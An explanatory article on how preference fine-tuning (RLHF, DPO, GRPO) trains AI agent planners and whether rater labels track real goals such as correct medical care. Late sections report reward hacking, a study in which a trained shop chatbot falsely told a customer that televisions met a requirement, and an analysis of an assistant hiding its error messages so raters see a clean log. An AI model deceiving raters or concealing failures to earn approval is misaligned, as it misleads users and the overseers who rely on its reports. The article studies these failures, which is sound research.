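# Preference-Based Fine-Tuning of Agent Planners: Domain Goals or Rater Preferences

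## Agent planners and how preference data trains them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in steps. It picks an action, such as a question to the user or a call to a software tool, gets the result, and picks again until it finishes. The planner is the part of the agent that chooses those steps and their order. Developers usually make a planner by fine-tuning a general-purpose language model, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted dataset. One common kind of data is judgements about which of two plans is better.

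In a specialised field, those judgements are a proxy for the field's real goal. A hospital wants correct diagnoses and patients who recover, but a person comparing two plans on a screen observes neither. The question is therefore whether fine-tuning on preferences makes a planner better at the real goal or better at producing plans that the judges like. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability. That is some cause for concern in medicine, where choosing a patient's next test is not a matter of style.

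### The parts of an agent

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The agent can question him, order tests and finally recommend an action. In *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain*, Inoue and Minamino (2024) write that doctors usually begin by asking about the character, location and duration of the pain, and that they record the heart's electrical activity with an electrocardiogram (ECG) within ten minutes of arrival. They recommend repeat ECGs when a doctor suspects a heart attack or a related loss of blood supply to the heart, and they treat blood markers as complementary.

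Suppose the man's ECG fits a heart attack. The planner could go straight to treatment, or it could first order a CT scan to look for a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome*, a study of emergency visits in southern Sweden in 2017 and 2018, found that doctors initially missed 16 of 98 patients with an acute aortic emergency. Of the missed patients, 43% had ECG changes of the kind that suggest a heart attack, compared with 15% of those diagnosed at the first visit. But scanning everyone is no solution, so the longest plan is not necessarily the best one for this man. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* says that fewer than 10% of emergency patients with chest pain have a heart attack or a related condition, and that over-testing leads to needless invasive procedures while under-testing leads to missed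 disease.

Handling the patient involves three jobs. The planner chooses what to ask or order. An executor carries out each step, such as ordering the scan and fetching the result. A generator then writes the final answer, here the recommendation that the doctor reads. A single model can do all three, but researchers often split them up. *From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that writes a plan from the task instruction and a separate "actor" model that follows it. In AgentFlow, the system presented in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the planner instead picks one step at a time, using a memory of earlier results. An executor runs the step, a verifier checks whether the agent has gathered enough information, and a generator writes the answer. All four modules start from the same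 7-billion-parameter model, and only the planner is trained.

The full record of one run is a trajectory. In symbols,

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T),$$

where $x$ is the case as it first presents, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what comes back, and $a_T$ is the final decision. For the man with chest pain, $a_1$ might be a question about where the pain spreads, $o_1$ his reply, $a_2$ the ECG, and so on up to the recommendation. The rule that gives each possible next action a probability is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Training a planner means changing $\theta$.

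### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to do that is imitation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the developers collect examples of good plans and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce them. With $y$ for a plan and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of examples, training minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to plan $y$ for case $x$. The loss falls as that probability rises. For chest pain, the examples could be consultations by experienced emergency doctors.

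SFT needs someone who can demonstrate a good plan, and it gives the model no feedback on its own mistakes. Mahmud and Wang (2026), in *Geometry-Aligned LLM Fine-Tuning for Sequential Narrow-Opening Planning*, found this problem in a planner that steers a rigid object through a series of narrow gaps. Imitating human demonstrations gave the model no information about where or why its own routes failed, so they added feedback from a geometric checker and then a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model is updated based on a score for each attempt. A chest-pain planner has the same weakness, because expert consultations contain few examples of what to do after forgetting to ask about back pain.

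### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Comparing behaviours is easier for people than demonstrating them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A person can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer the robot through one or write a formula for it, and in some of the tasks people found it easier to compare clips than to score them numerically. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to train new behaviours such as the backflip.

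Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general language assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their recipe became the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, followed by three more stages.

The developers first collect preference pairs. Each pair has two outputs for the same case and a label marking the better one. For the man with chest pain, plan A might order the CT scan before treatment and plan B might treat at once. A rater (a doctor, a lay contractor or a language model) picks A. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, which gives many pairs from each ranking (36 from a ranking of nine).

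The next stage fits a reward model, a second network that takes a case and a plan and returns a single number. The bridge from numbers to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of plan $y$ for case $x$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If plan A scores 1.0 more than plan B, the formula predicts that raters prefer A about 73% of the time, because $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. A gap of 2.0 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

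To fit the scores, training minimises

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is now the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the plan the rater chose, $y_l$ is the plan the rater rejected, and $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters. If the model currently scores plan A 1.0 higher than plan B, the loss on that pair is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case the update narrows the gap. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time.

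Predicted preferences depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every plan for the man with chest pain would not change any prediction. As a result, when both plans in a pair miss the torn aorta, one is still labeled the winner, and the reward model fits that label the same way it fits any other.

In the last stage the planner itself changes. It proposes plans, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards higher scores. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The objective is

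$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's plans for the cases in $\mathcal{D}$. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the planner after SFT, and $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from that reference. It equals the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's own plans. The constant $\beta$ controls how heavily this movement is penalized. If the planner is ten times as likely as the reference to produce a certain plan, that plan's score falls by $\beta \ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the deduction is 0.23, which a modest lead in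 reward easily outweighs.

This KL penalty is needed because the reward model has been fitted only to plans like those the raters saw. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Far from that region, a plan can score well for reasons unrelated to its quality, a problem known as reward hacking.

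The objective doesn't refer to the patient's actual disease, which affects training only through its influence on the raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF is laborious, since it trains a separate reward model and then needs fresh samples from the policy throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both, which they named direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their starting point is that the policy which maximises the KL-penalised objective has a known form,

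$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so each plan keeps its old probability, scaled up or down according to its score. Solve this for the score and it becomes $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the case. The Bradley-Terry formula uses just the difference between two scores for one case, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy directly. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio that compares how likely a plan is now with how likely it was at the start. The loss is then

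$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The average is over the preference pairs, and the other symbols are defined as before. The scaled logarithm of the ratio, $\beta\log\rho(y)$, serves as the reward. Before training, both ratios equal one, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of one half. Suppose training doubles the probability of plan A, which the rater chose, and halves that of plan B. With $\beta = 0.5$, the implied probability that a rater prefers A rises to two thirds. The method gives more weight to pairs that the current model ranks in the opposite order to the rater.

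Tan and colleagues trained their planner this way, with SFT first and DPO second. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss because DPO is sensitive to length and can drift towards longer plans. On household tasks not seen in training, an 8-billion-parameter actor succeeded 19% of the time without a plan and 59% of the time with one from the trained planner. This large gain shows that comparisons between plans can teach planning skill. For most pairs, Tan and colleagues ran the actor several times on each candidate plan and marked the plan with the higher average reward as preferred, so the label measured success at the task. No rater chose the preferred plans, but the loss would have had the same form if raters had chosen the plans they found tidier.

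### Group relative policy optimisation

The fourth method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. PPO trains an extra network to estimate what score to expect, so that it can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of outputs for the same case, then compares each one with the group's average:

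$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes that output up or down. Suppose the planner handles the man with chest pain four times and the trajectories score 8, 6, 5 and 1. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.55, so the advantages are 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. The update makes the trajectory that scored 8 more likely and pushes the one that scored 1 down more strongly, while the one that matched the average contributes nothing. If all four scores were equal, the planner would learn nothing from them, whether the trajectories were all excellent or all dangerous. The scores can come from a reward model, as in *DeepSeekMath*, or from a fixed check such as a match with a known diagnosis. A KL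 term again keeps the policy close to a reference model.

*PEARL* (2026) applies GRPO to a planner in this form, with a group of candidate plans for each query. Researchers still train planners with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a planner for mobile phone tasks, is first trained on planning and then learns online, while a verifier checks the interaction history and system records to determine whether each task was actually completed.

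### One score for many steps

RLHF was first developed on single answers. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts a typical answer from that period at around 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Agent runs now span ten to more than a hundred turns and often exceed 100,000 tokens, yet the feedback may still be a single label or score at the end. Working out which step deserves credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

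The arithmetic of a trajectory makes the difficulty plain. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the probability of a whole trajectory as the product of the probabilities of its actions:

$$\pi_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a preference loss on whole trajectories pushes on every action in the winning run with equal weight. Say the rater preferred the run with the CT scan, and that run also included a pointless repeat of a blood test. Training makes the scan and the pointless test more likely together.

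When two runs begin identically, the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening cancel. After the runs diverge, they no longer cancel exactly, even if most of the later steps are the same. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses such pairs, where the chosen and rejected plans may share most of their valid content and differ in one goal, one ordering decision or one priority. It uses a variant of DPO that limits drift token by token and gives harder pairs more weight. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) use DPO on a planner for a game-like world but don't expect precision from it. They call it a "lightweight plan-selection bias" that favours plans their acting agent can learn from early.

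A separate reward model does not remove the ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues scored each step and applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum, so a label on the whole clip constrains only that sum. Giving the scan one point and the repeated blood test none fits the rater's choice as well as the reverse. Other pairs, in which one step appears without the other, can show how much each contributes. Basic GRPO has a similar problem because it gives every token in a run the same advantage. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) criticises its group statistics for summarising whole runs without identifying which change of state altered the outcome. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

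Giving every step in a run the same credit matters less in practice than the arithmetic suggests, at least when runs are plentiful. A pointless blood test appears in failed runs as well as successful ones, so its credit tends to average out over thousands of runs. AgentFlow (Li et al.) relies on this averaging when it gives every turn the same final reward, and it still beat the strongest comparable systems by an average of 14.9% on search tasks and 4.1% on scientific ones. However, its reward depended on a known correct answer, and its planner kept generating new runs as it learned. A fixed file of a few thousand preference pairs provides much less data to average over.

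When planning and answer-writing are separate, a rater who sees only the final recommendation may mark down a sound series of tests because the write-up was poor. In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) removed the answer from the reward. They trained only the planner, and a language model scored whether its tool calls were complete. With an 8-billion-parameter model, completeness on their ordinary test set was 82.7%, compared with 69.6% under training on final answers. This comparison slightly favors the method, because completeness was also what it trained on. Accuracy on a public set of questions with known answers is better evidence. It rose from 45.2% to 51.6%, even though the model that wrote the answers had no extra training.

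Other methods estimate credit turn by turn. *TRACE* (2026) does so for long agent runs without training an additional model to judge progress. Zhang identifies a limit on what such estimates can establish from a written record alone. Suppose doctors scan only the patients who look pale, nobody records the pallor, and every patient recovers. The pale patients might have died without the scan, or they might have recovered anyway and a scan would have harmed the others. The records are identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the records can determine whether the scan helped or hurt. Zhang proposes restoring the situation just before the step and trying a different action, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real patient.

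## Who or what supplies the preference labels

A preference pair records which plan won but not why, so different sources can produce the same row of data. For the man with chest pain, an emergency doctor might read plan A (scan first) and plan B (treat at once) and pick A. A language model might also pick A. Or a developer might run both plans on a few hundred simulated patients, some of them with a torn aorta, and find that more survive under A.

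The term "preference-based" describes a training method and does not specify whose judgement the labels express. For some recent planners, the labels do not express any person's opinion, although the term suggests that they do.

### Labels from execution results

The household planner of Tan and colleagues is a good example. Its tasks come from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent has to find an apple, say, and put it on a side table. The simulator returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. A second set of tasks, simple science experiments, returns a score between 0 and 1. The score of a plan $p$ is the actor's average reward over $K$ attempts:

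$$Q(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r(u, e_i),$$

where $u$ is the task and $e_i$ is the trajectory of attempt $i$. Suppose $K$ is 5. A plan with four successes gets 0.8 and a plan with two gets 0.4, so the first becomes the chosen plan and the second the rejected one.

The label records only which plan won, so four successes against two enters training in the same form as five against none. With only five attempts per plan, chance also affects the label. If the two plans really succeed 80% and 40% of the time, five attempts each will rank them correctly in about 86% of comparisons, tie them in 10% and reverse them in 4%. The bigger problem is with equally good plans. Two plans that both succeed 60% of the time will still differ by two or more successes in about a third of comparisons, and the resulting pairs train the planner to prefer one over the other for no reason. But these errors are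 as likely to favour one plan as the other, so they mostly cancel over thousands of pairs, and more attempts per plan reduce them further.

Tan and colleagues built two kinds of pairs from these scores. For the first kind, their planner, after SFT, wrote two plans with equal levels of detail, and they preferred the one with the higher average score. The second kind teaches the planner how much detail a task needs. GPT-4o wrote five plans per task, each at three levels of detail, for 15 versions in total. The researchers ran all of them, kept the version with the highest average reward and the fewest levels, and paired it with versions that had a different number of levels.

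Applying DPO to the SFT planner with both kinds together raised an 8-billion-parameter actor's success rate from 49% to 54% on household tasks similar to those in training. It also raised the average score on the science tasks from 0.51 to 0.59. However, DPO on the first kind alone left household success at 49% and lowered the science score to 0.48. This is surprising if execution results are a good source of labels. One plausible reason is that each task had only two candidate plans, so many pairs contain plans of nearly equal quality, where the noise is worst. The test sets are also small (134 to 211 tasks), so a gap of a few points could be chance.

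An execution label also measures how well a plan works for one actor. Tan and colleagues' results give mixed support to their conclusion that developers should label plans with the same actor that will later follow them. For an actor from the Qwen model family, switching from labels based on Llama's runs to labels based on Qwen's own raised the score on familiar science tasks from 0.46 to 0.59 but lowered success on familiar household tasks from 85% to 75%.

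### Labels from a symbolic planner

Some plans can be checked automatically without a simulated world. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained models to translate a task description into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A symbolic planner, a conventional search program, then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the model omits a road between two places, the file is still valid PDDL, but the planner can't find a way for a truck to reach its destination.

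The researchers always use the reference file as the chosen file in a preference pair. To make the rejected file, they use a program to alter the reference, then run the symbolic planner on the result. They keep an altered file if the planner finds no solution or finds one much worse than the original. They do this before training, so DPO itself needs no calls to the planner.

These labels are easy to produce and reproducible, and neat formatting can't influence them. But the symbolic planner only checks whether a file has a good solution, and it has no access to what the user wanted. If an altered file sends the parcel to the wrong town, at the same distance as the right one, the planner finds an equally good solution. The filter then throws the file out, so no pair teaches the model to avoid that mistake. A clinical equivalent is a series of tests that a hospital could easily carry out,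 but for a disease the patient doesn't have.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training raised the share of readable files that the symbolic planner could solve from 10% to 80%. For a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, the share fell from 38% to 30%. Jiang and colleagues report no comparison that separates the effect of DPO from that of SFT, so it is hard to tell from either result how much the preference pairs contributed.

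### People comparing plans

When running a plan is slow, expensive or dangerous, people can judge its text instead. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how they do this. The planners in the study answer business questions about customer calls by splitting each question into steps and assigning each step to one of three tools: a database query, a search through call transcripts, or a language model that combines the results. One example is a request for the quality scores of unresolved calls in which the customer's mood went from negative to positive. The best plan has six steps, partly because the database tool can't track a change of mood within a call and the planner has to find it in the transcripts.

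Two in-house annotators labelled each item independently, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The annotators had four main jobs:

- They wrote or corrected the best possible plan for each question.
- They tagged faults in single steps from a fixed list, such as the wrong tool, an instruction too complex for one call, or a filter that an earlier step had already applied.
- They ranked the three best versions of each plan on seven criteria. One of these was whether the plan would fully answer the question if every step ran perfectly.
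- They rated on a seven-point scale how close the second-best version came to the best.

The two annotators agreed on 80% to 91% of items, depending on the job. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Nathan and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was highest for the seven criteria, at 0.82. With raw agreement of 90.9%, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items. It was lowest, at 0.66, for a comparison of the plans that the two annotators produced when they revised the same draft. By the usual convention, anything above 0.6 counts as substantial.

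This is good agreement for such complicated objects, but it shows only that two people following the same guidelines reach similar verdicts. The guidelines told annotators, for example, to prefer the word "interaction" to "call" unless the question specifically said "call". Two careful annotators will agree on that whether or not it changes the answer the customer gets. The annotators also never ran the tools, so they were predicting whether a plan would answer the question.

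Nathan and colleagues partly tested that prediction. They executed human-written plans for 200 questions and compared the answers with those from plans written by a language model and from the company's existing system, which has no planner. An LLM judge placed the answer from the human plan among the best for 59% of questions, compared with 43% for the existing system and 33% for the machine-written plans. On 100 real customer questions, which had no human plans, the machine-written plans did better than the existing system, with answers among the best for 66% of questions compared with 51%.

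The human plans therefore led to answers that the judge preferred. It is less clear whether those answers were more often correct, because the judge had no ground truth for counts and percentages and was instructed not to focus on their correctness. An answer with the wrong escalation rate could win by being more complete.

Nathan and colleagues used the annotators' labels to tune automatic evaluators. They did not fine-tune a planner on the labels but suggest doing so as a next step, which would take little extra work because each ranking already contains a better and a worse plan. Clinicians produce similar labels in their ordinary work whenever they override a suggested order.

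### AMIE and its mixture of labels

A third option is to ask a language model which output is better. An LLM judge can label thousands of pairs in the time a doctor needs for a few, though whether it judges plans accurately is a separate question. Developers often combine such labels with human ones, as Google did for AMIE, a research system that consults with patients by text chat over several visits. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) describes the system's two parts. The Dialogue Agent talks to the patient and decides what to ask next. The Mx (management) Agent reads clinical guidelines and writes the care plan, including tests, treatments and follow-up visits, so it does most of the planning.

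The preference training applied to the Dialogue Agent. After SFT, the researchers applied RLHF, with a reward model fitted to 4,483 pairs from six datasets:

| Task | Pairs | Outputs compared | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reply in a consultation | 470 | AMIE and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Clinical experts chose |
| Managing a heart patient | 1,473 | AMIE and a human expert | Expert's answer wins by default |
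| Managing a breast cancer patient | 100 | AMIE and a human expert | Expert's answer wins by default |
| Next reply in a consultation | 2,184 | AMIE or Gemini 1.5 Pro, against Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both |
| Explaining the answer to an exam question | 191 | Two outputs of Med-PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both |
| Summarising a health record | 65 | Two outputs of Med-PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both |

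People compared two outputs in only about a tenth of these pairs. Another 35% rest on the assumption that a human expert's answer beats AMIE's. This is close to imitation learning, with AMIE's answer added as an example of what to avoid. The experts wrote shorter and more specific answers, so the reward model could have learned to recognise experts by their brevity. To prevent this, the researchers rewrote AMIE's answers for the heart cases in the experts' style.

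The remaining 54% of the labels came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored each output from 1 to 7. In the largest dataset it labeled, Gemini scored some of its own replies. In the exam dataset, the prompt included the correct answer, so the scores compared the quality of two explanations.

Palepu and colleagues write that the reward model uses this mixture to predict how a rater, "human or LLM", would rate a response. A response can therefore earn a high score because clinicians would approve of it, because it resembles an expert's answer, or because Gemini would rate it well.

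An LLM judge also influenced the Mx Agent's design. The researchers tried out designs on 20 practice scenarios, and Gemini 1.5 Pro compared each generated care plan with one written by a person. These comparisons guided choices such as how much guideline text to give the agent. Gemini favoured the generated plans 75% to 95% of the time on average, which Palepu and colleagues link to a known bias of automatic judges towards machine-written text. They therefore relied on the differences between designs rather than the rates themselves, and clinicians looked over five samples.

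They then tested the whole system against 21 primary care physicians. Trained actors played the patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. The actors did each scenario once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians, also blinded, rated the results. They judged the plan appropriate overall for 88% of AMIE's first visits and 74% of the physicians', but the difference was no longer significant at later visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were sufficiently precise in 94% of first visits and the physicians' in 67%, and this lead persisted. The physicians were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the follow-up visits (83% against 79% at the second), though that gap could easily be chance.

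These results are strong for AMIE, but they are little evidence about preference training. The trial had no version of AMIE without preference training, and the care plans came from the Mx Agent, which was not trained that way. Most of the outcomes were also ratings, though well-informed ones, because each scenario had a known diagnosis and a reference plan. The main exception is a multiple-choice test about medicines, with answers fixed in advance and checked by pharmacists. With reference material available, AMIE scored 58% on the harder questions and the physicians scored 48%, while their scores on the easier questions did not differ significantly. But AMIE used the Mx Agent for this test as well.

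### Preferred answers and correct answers

The link between DPO and clinical accuracy looks more direct in a study by Savage and colleagues (2025) in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They trained two small models on clinical reasoning, and accuracy was 28% and 33% with SFT and 36% and 40% with DPO. These results don't prove that learning from preferences makes a model a better clinician.

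Whether the gains of eight and seven points show that clinicians' preferences track accuracy depends on where the rejected answers came from. A task that researchers can score for accuracy already has known answers, so the simplest way to build a pair is to label a right answer as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. In that case, the gains would show that DPO can teach correctness, but they would not reflect clinicians' preferences. If clinicians instead chose between two answers without seeing the answer key, the gains would be evidence that their preferences track accuracy. The percentages are consistent with both possibilities, so on their own they support only the claim that DPO can teach correctness.

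### When a label carries information about the goal

A preference label can carry information about the domain goal only if the process that produced it depended on something that changes when the goal is met. Execution results meet this condition most directly. In an ALFWorld task that requires putting an apple on a side table, the label depends on whether the apple ends up there. This is harder in medicine, because nobody can treat the same patient five times with each plan, and a simulator includes only the medical knowledge its developers built into it. If none of the simulated patients has a torn aorta, a plan that checks for one will look like a waste of time.

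Raters and LLM judges can also supply labels that favour the plan with the better outcome, provided they can tell from the text which plan that will be, or know the result before they choose. They don't need to be right every time. Suppose doctors pick the better plan in 70% of comparisons for ordinary chest pain. With enough labels, the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section learns a score gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, in favour of the better plan, so the planner still learns to prefer it.

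Suppose that for torn aortas with a misleading ECG, the doctors pick the better plan only 40% of the time. The score gap becomes $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41, so the worse plan gets the higher score. More labels would reduce the noise from five runs of a simulator, but the doctors' errors are systematic, so more of their labels would only make the planner's estimate of the wrong gap more precise. Useful labels for these cases would have to come from a simulator that includes torn aortas, or from doctors who learn what the scan showed before they compare the plans.

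## The argument from rater preferences to domain goals

Whether preference labels lead to better medical care depends on what they measure. For instance, a patient may rate how well the planner explained itself, while a doctor may judge whether the plan is safe.

### Goal, accuracy, judgement and satisfaction

Four terms need exact definitions:

- The domain goal is the result the field exists to achieve. For this man, it is that he gets the care his condition needs, at a risk and burden he would accept.
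- Accuracy is whether the planner's final decision matches the right answer for the case. If his aorta is torn, the right answer is urgent treatment for the tear.
- Rater judgement is a rater's opinion of which plan serves the goal better, given what the rater can see.
- Rater satisfaction is how pleased the rater is with the output, for whatever reason.

A preference label records some mix of judgement and satisfaction, and both can favour a wrong decision. Suppose a man has a torn aorta, but the planner treats him for a heart attack without a scan and gives a clear explanation. A doctor who reads the plan beside an ECG that fits a heart attack may judge it sound, and the man may be pleased to get a quick answer. Now suppose the planner orders the scan, finds the tear and sends him to surgery, where he dies. The decision was accurate despite the outcome. If the planner finds the tear only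 after nine needless tests, its diagnosis is accurate but it serves the goal badly.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured satisfaction and benefit separately in a simulated shop where a chatbot advises a customer. Their "true utility" is −1 if the customer buys something that lacks a required feature, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Satisfaction is a rating from 1 to 5. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on feedback given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had the required resolution. A larger language model played the customers, so the experiment shows that satisfaction can rise while benefit falls, but not how often real people would be deceived.

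The clinical goal also has several parts. A rough formula is

$$G = C - w_H H - w_B B,$$

where $C$ is the value of taking the correct action, $H$ is the harm the plan causes, $B$ is its burden in time, discomfort and money, and the weights $w_H$ and $w_B$ set how much harm and burden count. Medicine can estimate $C$, $H$ and $B$, but the weights depend partly on the patient. One person would accept a risky operation for a chance of ten more years, and another would refuse it. The patient's own wishes are therefore a part of the goal, even though they are preferences. The difficulty with preference training is that the labels usually come from somebody else, who may know neither the patient's wishes nor the patient's disease.

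### Five premises

The argument that preference training leads to the domain goal needs five premises:

1. Raters can see what matters. Whatever makes one plan better than another shows up in the material they compare.
2. Their judgement follows the goal. Given that material, they tend to choose the plan that serves the goal better.
3. Their comparisons determine a reward. The choices contain enough information to fix how good each plan is, at least well enough to pick the best one.
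4. The reward model stays accurate on the plans that the trained planner will produce, which may look unlike the plans that raters saw.
5. Optimisation preserves the link between reward and goal, so that pushing the reward up also pushes the goal up.

If all five hold, training improves the planner. If one fails, training may still improve the planner, but this is no longer guaranteed. The household planner in the previous section improved even though its training labels had plenty of random error.

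Only experiments can settle whether people choose the plans that help them, or how far a developer can optimise a reward model before its errors outweigh the gains. Researchers have proved a good deal about what raters can see and what their comparisons can determine, which are partly mathematical questions.

### Two planners and a hundred patients

An invented example shows how the argument can fail even when every rater is careful. Planners P and Q each handle the same 100 patients. In 95 routine cases both act correctly, and raters prefer Q's plans 60 to 40, perhaps because they are shorter. In the other 5, the patient has a hidden emergency that P catches and Q misses. The raters never learn what happened, and they prefer Q's plans 55 to 45. A correct action scores 1 point and a missed emergency scores minus 10.

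| | 95 routine cases | 5 emergencies | All 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by Q | 60% | 55% | 59.75% |
| Average value of P | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Average value of Q | 1 | −10 | 0.45 |

Q wins almost 60% of comparisons but is worth less than half as much as the alternative. Training on these labels would move a planner towards Q in both kinds of case.

The raters may prefer Q in routine cases because it has a real advantage, such as fewer tests, that is missing from the table. But for Q to match P, that advantage would have to be worth about 0.58 points in every routine case, more than half the value of treating the patient correctly. A slightly shorter plan is unlikely to be worth that much.

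Showing raters the outcomes might not fix the problem. Routine cases outnumber emergencies 19 to 1, so even if raters then preferred P in every emergency, Q would still win 57% of all comparisons, and anyone choosing between the two planners by win rate would still choose Q.

A reward model can do better than a win rate because it scores plans case by case. It could learn to favour P's approach in emergencies and Q's in routine cases, and a planner that recognised the emergencies could use each approach where it is favoured. But a torn aorta can look like a heart attack. If the planner can't tell which patients have a torn aorta, it needs a single policy for all the patients who look alike, and that policy depends on how much weight each comparison gets.

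### Raters who see part of the run

Raters often don't see much of the work an agent does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose the run with the higher expected value under that belief. In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and can suppress its error messages. A rater who sees a clean log can't tell whether the assistant skipped a step or hid a failed attempt. A rater who gives it the benefit of the doubt will tend to prefer the clean log to one that shows an error.

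A clinical version, with invented numbers, works the same way. Suppose the planner's summary does not mention back pain, a warning sign of a torn aorta. The rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the planner asked and the man said no, which would be worth 1 point, and a 10% chance that the planner never asked, which would be worth −1. The rater therefore values the summary at

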